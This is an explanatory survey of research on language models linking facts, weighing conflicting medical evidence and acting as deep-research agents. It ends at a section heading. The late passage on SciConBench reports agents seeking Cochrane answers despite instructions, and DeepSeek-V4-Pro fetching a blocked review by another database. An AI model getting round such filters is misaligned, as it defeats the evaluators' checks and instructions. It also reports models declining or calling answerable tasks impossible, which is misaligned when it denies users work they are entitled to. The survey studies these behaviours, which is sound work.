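Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how the model learns the shared name. Training on the marriage teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but the combined question requires it to start a second lookup from "Hay". The internal form that suits producing the name may not suit starting a lookup from it. Writing the name down avoids the problem because the model can then read it as part of the text. Balesni and colleagues also tried storing the first fact in earlier layers than the second, so that the lookups could happen in the right order, but this didn't help.

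Models sometimes do combine facts they learned separately. In another experiment, researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created that person's favourite language. The model knew the invented facts almost perfectly and the real ones about 65% of the time. If it had always linked the two facts when it knew both, it would have answered about 64% of the combined questions correctly. It answered roughly 20% correctly, which is well above chance but less than a third of the expected rate.

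*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a similar failure in models trained on facts about 100,000 individuals. The models could often name the friend of a person in the held-out test group and give that friend's birthday, but they rarely answered correctly when asked directly for the birthday of the person's friend.

These results concern facts that a model recalls from training. If both facts are in the prompt, the model can attend to them together without recalling either. Balesni and colleagues tested this by prompting Llama 3 8B with the facts about one target and ten other sets of names, in random order. The model linked the right facts more often than chance without extra training or writing out intermediate steps. The chance-level result for separately learned facts therefore doesn't apply to a RAG system that has retrieved both passages.

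### Linking facts supplied in the prompt

Astaraki and colleagues also gave their models all the gold evidence for the chemistry questions. A four-step question came with only about 750 tokens of evidence, so input length was not the problem. The table compares three models' results when they received the evidence, when they were also told to reason step by step, and when they searched in stages instead.

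| Model | Gold evidence | Gold evidence, reasoning step by step | Searching in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard mode | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o normally answered in about ten tokens. When it wrote out its reasoning, it made half as many errors. Much of its apparent inability to combine the evidence therefore came from answering too soon. Even with reasoning, all three models got about a fifth of the questions wrong.

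Astaraki and colleagues attribute the further gain from searching to the way it breaks the problem into stages. That may be part of the reason, but each search also returned ten passages. Some of these probably contained helpful context that the gold paragraphs lacked, as earlier experiments with gold evidence suggest.

In 87% of the cases where the searching models were wrong, the correct answer was somewhere in the text they had retrieved. But their searches had covered every step of the chain in only about 59% of errors. Even that figure may be too high, because a step counted as covered if a passage merely mentioned the right substance or relation.

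*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, March 2026) splits the work into separate skills. It has 114 questions about invented companies, products and people, and it supplies the documents. Each of the 54 answerable questions comes with at least eight short documents. At most three of them contain the evidence, and the others share keywords with the question. In the remaining 60 questions, the evidence is missing, contradictory or cut off, and the model should say so.

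The integration questions require facts from two or three documents. The reasoning questions require a calculation or a conclusion that no document states. The logic questions require connecting terms that differ in wording or category, such as recognising that a ban on electronic devices applies to wireless earphones. The percentages below are for the English version.

| Model | Integration | Reasoning | Logic | Tables | Abstention |
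|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 74 | 90 | 84 | 93 |
| o3 | 83 | 87 | 90 | 81 | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 74 | 80 | 81 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92 | 57 | 60 | 52 | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 61 | 70 | 58 | 92 |

GPT-5 had the best overall score, 87.2%. GPT-4.1 beat it in the integration category, but the published scores imply that this category has only 12 questions, so the lead amounts to two questions. The scores also imply that abstention makes up 38% of the overall score, so a team that needs a model to combine documents should look at the separate category scores.

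Claude Sonnet 4 scored low partly because it declined to answer 37% of the answerable English questions. Other models made errors when combining documents that differed slightly. When asked for the prices of three meeting-room services, one model missed a note changing one company's price and gave the basic fee for all three. Nearly all models also failed when the benchmark split a large table into pieces and shuffled them, even though each piece kept its column headings.

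### Counting across a long text

Some questions depend on hundreds of small pieces of evidence. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can total up facts from a text that contains everything they need. The synthetic half consists of items such as text messages, each with a date and a user number. A model might have to count the spam messages, or work out whether spam became more common after a certain date. The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons, with questions about dice rolls and spells that fans had counted by hand.

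| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 128,000 tokens | One episode | Three episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

These scores include partial credit for numerical answers. A count that is off by one earns 75% of the credit, and one that is off by five earns 24%. The added text usually contains more items to count, unlike the filler in the earlier experiments, so difficulty increases with length.

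To check whether the models were misclassifying the items, Bertsch and colleagues put the correct label beside each one. This raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in picking out the relevant items and adding them up.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. Raising GPT-5-nano's reasoning effort improved its synthetic scores on short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. Other models reached their token limits while reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56% of its sampled attempts, apparently because it tried to label every item before selecting the relevant ones. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the synthetic questions.

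GPT-5.2 often described the task as impossible. At the same length, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. Over all questions, GPT-5.2 got about 17% right and GPT-5 about 37%. GPT-5.2 may have attempted the easier questions, so its higher accuracy on them doesn't show that it counts better.

GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower on the transcripts when it was limited to at most five steps of keyword search than when it read them in full. For the synthetic items, a more promising approach is to have the model label each item separately and have a program count the labels. Bertsch and colleagues accept that this could work in theory. The transcripts are harder to divide up, because players may discuss one spell for many turns or later revise what happened.

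### Finding the evidence and combining it

*A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) tested both parts of the work together with DeepSynth, a set of 120 tasks written by 16 experts. The tasks require an average of 4.2 web pages and 7.5 intermediate steps each. The experts recorded these steps along with the answers. In one task, the model has to find which countries outside the ASEAN group of Southeast Asian states had recovered to at least 95% of their 2019 visitor numbers to Singapore by 2023, and why their people travelled.

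The answers have several parts, and the F1 score gives credit for each part that matches exactly. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the highest F1, at 8.97 out of 100, and got three of the 120 tasks completely right. It scored 17.5% on a more lenient measure that allowed small numerical differences. GPT-5.2-Pro, the newest model tested on the full set, had an F1 of 8.70. It was among the models that Paul and colleagues tested without search tools, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would combine the right pages.

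Giving models the recorded steps, but not the intermediate answers, raised F1 from 3.3 to 12.9 for o3 and from 3.5 to 9.4 for GPT-4.1. Poor planning was therefore part of the problem, but the models still got most answers wrong when they had a correct plan. Paul and colleagues also examined 32 failures of a web agent running GPT-4.1. They found navigation errors in 15 and synthesis errors in 16, and some failures involved more than one kind of error.

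Paul and colleagues then had three models report the result of each step on 40 of the tasks. After a failed step, the next one failed at least 91% of the time, which they attribute to errors spreading along the chain. Errors probably do spread, but this figure is weak evidence for it because nearly all the later steps failed, so a failed step would usually precede another failure even if the two were unrelated. The final answers, with F1 scores of 17 to 20, also scored higher than any of the intermediate steps, so the models evidently did not reach all of them through those steps.

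*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on fixed collections of workplace documents instead of the open web. The benchmark has 362 questions and 9,664 documents, far too much text for a model to read at once. An agent has to find figures in several files, reconcile their units and dates, and calculate a single number. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 54.7%. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 3.0%.

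Guo and colleagues discarded any question that GPT-5.5 and two DeepSeek models all answered correctly. This made the benchmark harder, but it also removed questions that GPT-5.5 could answer while keeping those that only Gemini could. Gemini's 4.7-point lead may partly result from this selection, and it is also small enough to be due to chance.

### What reasoning models have fixed

Reasoning models have greatly reduced the compositionality gap for short chains because they write down the intermediate fact before using it. But *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still sometimes got a step wrong even when they took the right number of steps. DeepSeek-R1 also took unnecessary steps on 60% of questions that required an implicit inference.

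With newer models, supplying the complete evidence matters more than removing every irrelevant page. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on long documents, giving them either the pages that contained the evidence (the gold pages) or the top three search results. On questions that didn't involve charts, the strong models lost accuracy only when the search had missed a gold page, which happened for 153 of 1,039 questions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 2.8 to 4.3 points higher with the whole document than with the search results, but even the best whole-document scores were 2.3 to 4.8 points below those with the gold pages.

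Better reasoning can't reliably make up for a figure that the search never found. Long counts also remained difficult for the reasoning models tested on *Oolong*, which did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. On those tasks, a model that can correctly divide the text into items and write code to count them has an advantage over one that tries to keep the total in its written reasoning.

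## Weighing evidence that is weak or conflicting

A model that has found and understood every relevant study can still draw the wrong conclusion by giving the studies the wrong weight. Trials differ in size, quality and results, so reviewers have to decide how much each one should count.

### How reviewers combine studies

Reviewers often combine trials in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of their results. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. Two large trials compared the vaccine Shanchol with a placebo over two years. Each result is a risk ratio, meaning the risk of cholera in the vaccinated group divided by the risk in the placebo group. It was 0.24 in one trial and 0.55 in the other. The reviewers averaged the logarithms of these ratios:

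pooled log risk ratio = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

Here yᵢ is the log risk ratio in trial i, SEᵢ is its standard error, and τ² is an estimate of how much the true effect varies from trial to trial.

The two results differ by more than chance would explain, and the reviewers' τ² was 0.33. That makes the weights almost equal and gives a pooled ratio of 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.81. If τ² were zero, the more precise trial would get 65% of the weight, and the pooled ratio would be 0.32, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.38. The vaccine worked in both trials, but the difference in how well it worked makes the interval about six times as wide. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate-certainty.

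Pooling can also reveal an effect that no single trial establishes. One review compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths in CPR given by untrained bystanders. None of the three trials showed a significant difference in survival, but the pooled ratio was 1.21 in favour of continuous compressions, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.46. If the trials had been equally large and all produced that ratio, each would have had an interval of about 0.88 to 1.66, which includes 1 (no difference).

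In all three comparisons below, no trial that compared the two treatments directly had a significant main result. The reviewers still reached three different verdicts.

| Comparison | Outcome | Reviewers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CPR with continuous compressions or with pauses for breaths | Survival | Higher with continuous compressions |
| Closing a small hole in the heart or giving drugs | Stroke prevention | No difference |
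| Two ways of managing fluids during surgery | Major complications | Uncertain effect |

Counting the trials that agree would therefore give the same answer in all three cases. For the surgical fluids, the reviewers doubted the evidence because the trials had flaws, the estimates were imprecise and some comparisons were indirect. In one trial, major complications affected 5% of one group and 15% of the other, a large difference that could still have been due to chance. GPT-4.1 listed these results correctly and answered "no difference".

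### Models with the same studies as the reviewers

The three comparisons come from MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions that Polzak and colleagues based on the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews. The model receives the studies the reviewers used, so it doesn't have to search. It chooses between "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a definite conclusion, while "insufficient data" means the studies had too little data to analyse. In RoBBR, models rate a study's flaws, whereas MedEvidence tests whether they take such flaws into account when choosing an answer.

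Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models for the version presented at the ICLR conference, one more than in the first version from May 2025. DeepSeek V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had the highest accuracy at 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 had 60.4%, each with a margin of error of about six points. The published percentages correspond to 250 scored questions, not 284. Without the studies, DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4%, so its answers did depend on what it read.

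Three clinicians who had no part in the project answered 20 questions each from the same material, spending about ten minutes per question. They scored 65% to 75%, averaging 71.7%. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lag behind experts, but 20 questions are too few to establish a nine-point gap. The clinicians also agreed with each other only moderately (multi-rater kappa of 0.43).

On average, the models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". Even the more accurate models seldom chose it and often answered "no difference" instead. One such question compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff exposed to COVID-19. In the only study, the rate ratio for symptomatic infections was 0.96, with an interval of about 0.75 to 1.22. That is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to a fifth more, and many staff test results were missing.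 The reviewers called the effect uncertain, but DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It also relied on the figure for symptomatic infections, although the question asked about all infections.

DeepSeek V3 sometimes did better. In a trial of 87 infants, two in one group and none in the other developed a serious bowel disease. DeepSeek V3 noted that the trial was small and had few cases, and it was the only one of 24 models to answer "uncertain effect".

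Some of the confusion between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" may come from the labels. If a review reported "no significant difference", the annotators recorded "no difference". But reviewers can write "no significant difference" either when they have good evidence that two treatments work equally well or when they failed to detect a difference. For the heart procedure, DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because one of the three trials had shown a benefit in two secondary analyses. The benchmark counts this as wrong. The model gave the secondary results too much weight, since reviewers usually rely on the main analysis, which compares patients by the treatment they were assigned. Still, a reader could reasonably be unsure of the effect after reading those trials.

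### Attempts to improve the verdicts

Reasoning models were not consistently better. DeepSeek V3 beat the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by about four points, but Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 49.2% to 58.0% after training on R1's output. Reasoning helps when a model has to link facts in a chain, but it may do little for a model that hasn't learned when to pool results or when to discount them.

None of the medically fine-tuned models beat the general model it was based on, and most did worse. These scores don't measure medical judgement alone, because the medical models often failed to answer in the required format and had trouble with long inputs. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, for example, scored 60% on questions that came only with abstracts, close to GPT-4.1's 61.5%, but 3% on questions that came only with full papers.

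Polzak and colleagues also tried an expert-guided prompt, in which the model had to summarise each study, note its design and population, grade its level of evidence, and only then answer from the summaries. This helped the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's performance by nearly 20%. The summaries may have dropped figures the model needed. The grading scale in the prompt also depends mainly on the type of study, so it does little to separate good randomized trials from poor ones, which is the judgement Cochrane reviewers mostly have to make.

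Worked examples in the prompt had mixed effects too. Three examples raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 56.4% to 61.9% and lowered DeepSeek V3's from 62.4% to 57.5%.

### Agreement as judged by the model under test

DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions where every source agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% of those where none did. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a failure to evaluate evidence critically. However, they counted a source as agreeing if DeepSeek V3, given only that source, answered the benchmark question the same way as the review.

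For a question with a single source, measuring agreement and measuring success are nearly the same test. If DeepSeek V3 answers correctly, the question goes into the full-agreement group and counts as a success, and if it answers wrongly, the question goes into the no-agreement group and counts as a failure. A gap between the groups would therefore appear even if real agreement between studies had no effect. Questions with several sources have a milder form of the problem, because a model that reads each study correctly on its own will probably also do well when it reads them together.

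Two clinicians checked the labels by answering 50 questions each from one randomly chosen source. They agreed with DeepSeek V3's labels 74% of the time, so the labels are informative, but about a quarter are open to dispute. Labels from clinicians or from an unrelated model, applied only to questions with several sources, would show how much of the gap remains.

The measure also combines two situations. Sources can fail to match the review because they contradict each other, or because they all agree but the reviewers reached a different conclusion, as with CPR. When DeepSeek V3 answers a question like the CPR one correctly, it may have combined the results successfully. Some of the 41% could therefore be evidence that the model can weigh studies, though slight variation in its answers between runs would also produce some correct answers in this group.

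### Whether the abstracts were enough

The benchmark has full text for only 114 of its 329 studies, and the models received abstracts for the rest. Annotators kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis gave figures for both groups and for the difference between them. This check makes it likely that a reader could estimate the effect, but doesn't ensure that they could find reasons to doubt it.

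Reasons to doubt a result are often in the methods section. In one review of when to start HIV treatment, the reviewers called an effect uncertain partly because the people assessing a complication knew which treatment each patient had received. An abstract may leave that out. If it does, a model that answers "higher" from the abstract has drawn a fair conclusion from the evidence it has, but the benchmark counts its answer as a lack of scepticism.

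Another question was whether methylphenidate reduces fatigue in Parkinson's disease. According to the abstract, fatigue fell significantly with methylphenidate and not significantly with the placebo, but that doesn't establish a significant difference between the groups. The reviewers compared the two improvements directly and found no difference. All 24 models got the question wrong. DeepSeek V3, which answered "lower", should have identified the faulty comparison, but it couldn't have calculated the correct one because the abstract gave no figures for the placebo group.

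Models can reach the wrong verdict even when the full paper is available, as with the COVID-19 question. Full text raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 4.8 points over abstracts alone, but most of the weakest models did better with abstracts, probably because abstracts are shorter. Supplying full papers would therefore help strong models somewhat but still leave many verdicts wrong.

### When sources contradict each other

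*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a common way of sorting knowledge conflicts into three kinds. Passages in the prompt can contradict each other, or a passage can contradict the model's parametric knowledge. The parametric knowledge can also be inconsistent, so that the model answers differently when the question is reworded.

When sources conflict, models often rely on simple cues. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) describes a synthetic test in which text summaries, numerical data and outputs from external tools supported incompatible conclusions. The models followed the most recent source more consistently than the one the prompt described as more reliable. Forecasts from external tools also influenced them disproportionately, even when those forecasts conflicted with direct evidence in the prompt. Recency is a sensible guide to a current address or price, but a small trial should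 not outweigh a large older one just because it is newer.

Repetition is another unreliable cue. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), one prompt contains a table from a civil registry and two tables that contradict it, each from a different social media user. In another version, both contradicting tables come from the same user. The second table adds evidence only if its source is independent of the first, but Google's Gemma models also gave weight to repetition by the same user. Telling them to consider both credibility and repetition weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

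Search results often repeat the same evidence because many pages copy the same press release or report the same trial. The five trials in the cholera review appeared in 12 records. A system that counted each record as a separate study would count some patients more than once and make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### When a document contradicts what the model knows

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined how strongly a model's knowledge from training competes with a supplied document. It tested five models with 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Before each question came a false sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of an obscure film by Gus Trikonis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time.

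In another version, each model first answered from training and then saw the sentence with a note that a new source disagreed. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. A model may keep its answer because it is confident in the fact, or because it tends to stay consistent with its earlier reply. Confidence seems to matter, since all five models followed the false sentence less often when the subject was better known. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick followed it 84.6% of the time for the least-known third of the subjects and 53.8% for the best-known third.

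The wording of the task had an even larger effect. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the sentence in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. So they often still had the answer from training, but followed the supplied text by default.

Earlier experiments conflicted. In one, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the false documents. In the first experiment, researchers had replaced a name in an existing passage, so the remaining details still fitted the original person. In the second, the false passages were fluent and coherent. Testing a model on crudely altered passages therefore reveals little about how it would handle convincing ones.

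Resistance to documents is a problem when the facts have changed since training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents influenced models least on facts that change over time or are in dispute, where a recent document may be most useful. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect for frequently edited facts, but the test used mostly stable facts, such as a book's author.

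### When to resist a document

How a model should treat a document depends first on the question. If a user asks what a contract allows, the model should follow the contract, even if its terms are unusual. But if the user asks what is true, a document is only one piece of evidence.

Suppose documents of a certain kind are wrong 5% of the time, and one of them contradicts a model's belief. If the model was justifiably 99% sure, its odds of being right were 99 to 1. The contradiction multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.95, leaving about 5 to 1, or 84%, so the model should keep its belief and mention the disagreement. If it was only 60% sure, the same document reduces its confidence to about 7%, and it should accept the correction. The model should start with lower confidence in a fact that may have changed since training.

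In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) tested whether models reject false medical evidence. They asked seven model set-ups to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, using the abstracts of the original studies. They then reversed the factual claims in all the abstracts and repeated the test. Three language models scored the conclusions against the published ones on a scale from 0 to 5.

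| Model | Title only | True abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.80 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.70 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

According to Ha and colleagues, every model turned the false claims into a coherent but false conclusion. All the models scored lower with reversed abstracts than with only the title. But reversing the abstracts barely changed scores on a common measure of text similarity, because a false conclusion can use nearly the same words as a true one. Gemini's conclusions scored 0.855 with true abstracts and 0.845 with reversed ones.

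However, a low score here doesn't always mean poor judgement. Ha and colleagues reversed all the evidence, so no unaltered study remained to contradict it. Judging by their scores from the title alone, the models often didn't know the true conclusion, and a reader who knows little about a question is right to follow a dozen consistent studies. A harder but fairer test would reverse one study among many, or reverse only findings that the model demonstrably knows.

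MedMeta's ordinary results also help separate finding evidence from judging it. Gemini scored 3.17 when it searched 25,000 abstracts and 3.16 when it received the right ones, so better search would not have helped it. Part of the remaining shortfall could again come from using abstracts. Ha and colleagues kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions could be inferred from the abstracts, but they used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models they tested, to decide which ones qualified.

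In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on evidence that should look suspicious even to a non-specialist. They took 203 questions from MedEvidence and replaced the treatment, in both the questions and the studies, with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. The models mostly gave the same verdicts as before.

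Following the evidence is reasonable when the treatment is a made-up word, because new drugs have unfamiliar names, but not when it is mustard gas. The models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the strange treatments when they saw no studies, so they had some relevant knowledge, but the studies overrode it. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, every model's rate of "uncertain" answers was on average less than 13 percentage points higher for the strange treatments than for the real ones.

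Some models identified a problem but explained it away. One reasoned that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another instead stated that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article's findings, which is closer to what a careful reviewer would do. Such a reviewer would describe the reported result, explain why it is implausible, and avoid presenting it as medical advice.

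Mo and colleagues also measured the probability that a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, assigned to each answer before it wrote anything. Without studies, the model spread the probability over several answers. When given studies, it put nearly all the probability on one answer and almost none on "uncertain", even when the treatment was absurd.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A verdict of "lower" looks the same whether the model gave it a 55% or a 99% probability. Stating the probability is more informative if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true.

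In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) introduced EDB-Bio, a benchmark that tracks how a model's probability estimates change as evidence accumulates. Its 96,000 hypotheses concern the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need, and the links between genetic variants and human traits. For each hypothesis, a model receives up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, and estimates how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Igoe and colleagues repeated some of the questions with every number of results from 0 to 16 to see how the estimate changed.

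They scored the probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − θ)²

Here p is the stated probability, and θ is 1 if the hypothesis was supported and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score only when its stated probability matches its actual estimate.

Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 70%. If the model states p, its expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7. The table compares the Brier score with the absolute difference between p and θ, which is not a proper scoring rule.

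| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | **0.30** |

If a model is penalized by the distance between its stated probability and the outcome, it does best by claiming certainty in the likelier answer. Training only on whether verdicts are right or wrong has a similar weakness, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. The Brier score squares the distance, so when the true chance is 70%, it penalizes a stated 100% more on average than a stated 50%.

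Half of the hypotheses in EDB-Bio are true, so a program that always answered 50% would score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better because their probabilities were too low overall, a pattern Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. Both models still ranked hypotheses fairly well. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 rated the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time.

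That expectation may be partly sensible, since most gene-drug pairs a scientist could name probably have no notable effect, and the benchmark's even split is artificial. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration modestly but made the ranking worse, so an unsuitable starting point was not their only problem.

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on proper scoring rules and called the results Ibis0. The version with the best overall score reached a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time. Versions that state their probability in words were better calibrated but ranked pairs less accurately. When they trained on two of the three areas and tested on the third, calibration carried over but the ability to rank hypotheses did not. Calibration probably carried over partly because about half of the hypotheses in every area were true,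 so a model could learn that rate from two areas and apply it to the third.

The models also overreacted to individual results. This is compatible with underconfidence, because a model's probabilities can be too low on average and still jump too far with each new result. Igoe and colleagues measured each jump as a change in log-odds:

weight of evidence = log(p_after / (1 − p_after)) − log(p_before / (1 − p_before))

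They compared these weights with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. For untrained Qwen3 answering without reasoning, the justified change was only 0.13 times the change the model made. When the model moved from 50% to 80%, for example, the evidence typically justified a move to about 55%. For the corresponding trained version, the factor was 0.89, close to the ideal of 1. The Ibis0 version with the best Brier score reached only 0.41, so good final probabilities don't guarantee that a model weighs each result correctly.

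Another check used one supporting and one refuting result, whose combined weight should equal the sum of their separate weights. Untrained Qwen3's answers were off by a factor of nearly six in the odds, while the Ibis0 versions that state probabilities in words were off by a factor of less than 1.3. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects than to specific measurements that biologists considered more relevant.

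A single probability still doesn't show whether evidence is lacking or points to no difference, a distinction that Cochrane's verdicts make. A model might put the chance that a drug beats a placebo at 50% because it has seen no trials, or because several large trials found almost identical results. Reviewers would call the effect uncertain in the first case and report no difference in the second. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a belief. Their evidence also consists of short, structured results, which are much easier to weigh than full papers.

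Calibrated probabilities can also help choose what to look at next. Igoe and colleagues calculated which experiment was expected to reduce Ibis0's uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information, compared with at most 0.062 when they asked a model to choose. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked directly, so the improvement came from calculating with its probabilities.

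## Errors of agents that search for their own evidence

In most of the experiments described so far, the tester supplied the documents or a fixed collection to search. A deep research agent starts with only a question. It writes a search query, reads the results, opens some of the pages, and then either searches again or writes a report. In one test on health questions, OpenAI's o3-deep-research made about 15 search and browsing calls per question. A mistake in any of those calls can affect the conclusion, and readers can rarely tell from the finished report where it happened.

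Two research teams disagree about which stage usually fails. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) read 20 logs of agents answering health questions and found synthesis failures in 18. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) attributed more than 70% of chatbots' errors on news questions to retrieval. The teams disagree partly because they counted errors differently and partly because they used different questions.

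### Health questions with the published answer hidden

Jung and colleagues built SciConBench, a benchmark of more than 9,000 questions based on Cochrane reviews. Each question restates a review's objective, and the reference answer is the review authors' own conclusion. The agent searches the web and writes a paragraph. Language models then split both texts into atomic facts, which are statements that each contain a single piece of information, and compare them:

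factual precision = (share of the agent's facts that the review supports) × (1 − share that it contradicts)

factual recall = share of the reference facts that the agent's paragraph supports

Suppose an agent writes 30 facts, of which the review supports 15, contradicts 2 and doesn't mention 13. Its precision is 0.5 × (1 − 2/30) = 0.47. If its paragraph covers 3 of the 10 reference facts, its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 0.37.

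An agent with open web access could simply find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. Jung and colleagues therefore tested agents with and without a filter between the agent and its tools. The filter removes search results from Cochrane's websites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own titles, and anything published after the review. It also blocks opened pages that contain the word "Cochrane" or the review's title. The main test used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. These are the F1 scores:

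| System | No search | Search without filter | Search with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

With the filter on, o3-deep-research scored almost the same as GPT-5.1 from memory. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower with search than without it, although the gap is smaller than the test was designed to detect. Search may not have helped partly because many Cochrane reviews update older ones and usually reach the same conclusion, so a model could have learned the answer from an earlier edition. The scores alone don't show whether the agents found the wrong studies or misjudged the right ones.

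Newer models have done better, but most only slightly. On 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the filter on, and six other recent models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 covered the largest share of the reference facts (0.481) but came sixth of the seven because its precision was only 0.264. The sets of reviews differ, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress. The live SciConBench dashboard adds new reviews every month but keeps a fixed core set, which makes later comparisons cleaner.

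### Ready-made answers on the web

The filter lowered every system's score in the main test, with a drop of 0.170 for o3-deep-research. An unfiltered score therefore partly measures how well an agent finds conclusions that experts have already written. Finding such conclusions is useful to someone who wants an answer, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle a question that no review has covered.

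The agents were instructed not to rely on Cochrane reviews, with or without the filter, but many looked for them anyway. Jung, in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, connects this to evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and looks for its answers. A simpler explanation is also possible, since a good search about a treatment should turn up Cochrane reviews. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled a review's permanent identifier from training and used it to fetch the article through another database. The researchers then closed that route.

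A filter on the open web can miss a review's conclusion, because news coverage can repeat it without naming the review and an earlier edition may have a different title. The filter can also block legitimate evidence, because independent meta-analyses often contain the word "Cochrane" when their authors searched a Cochrane database or used its risk-of-bias tool. In a manual check of 150 tool outputs, no target review got through, and 88–100% of the blocked outputs, depending on the tool, were blocked correctly. Overblocking therefore probably explains only a small part of the drop.

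### The reading of 20 logs

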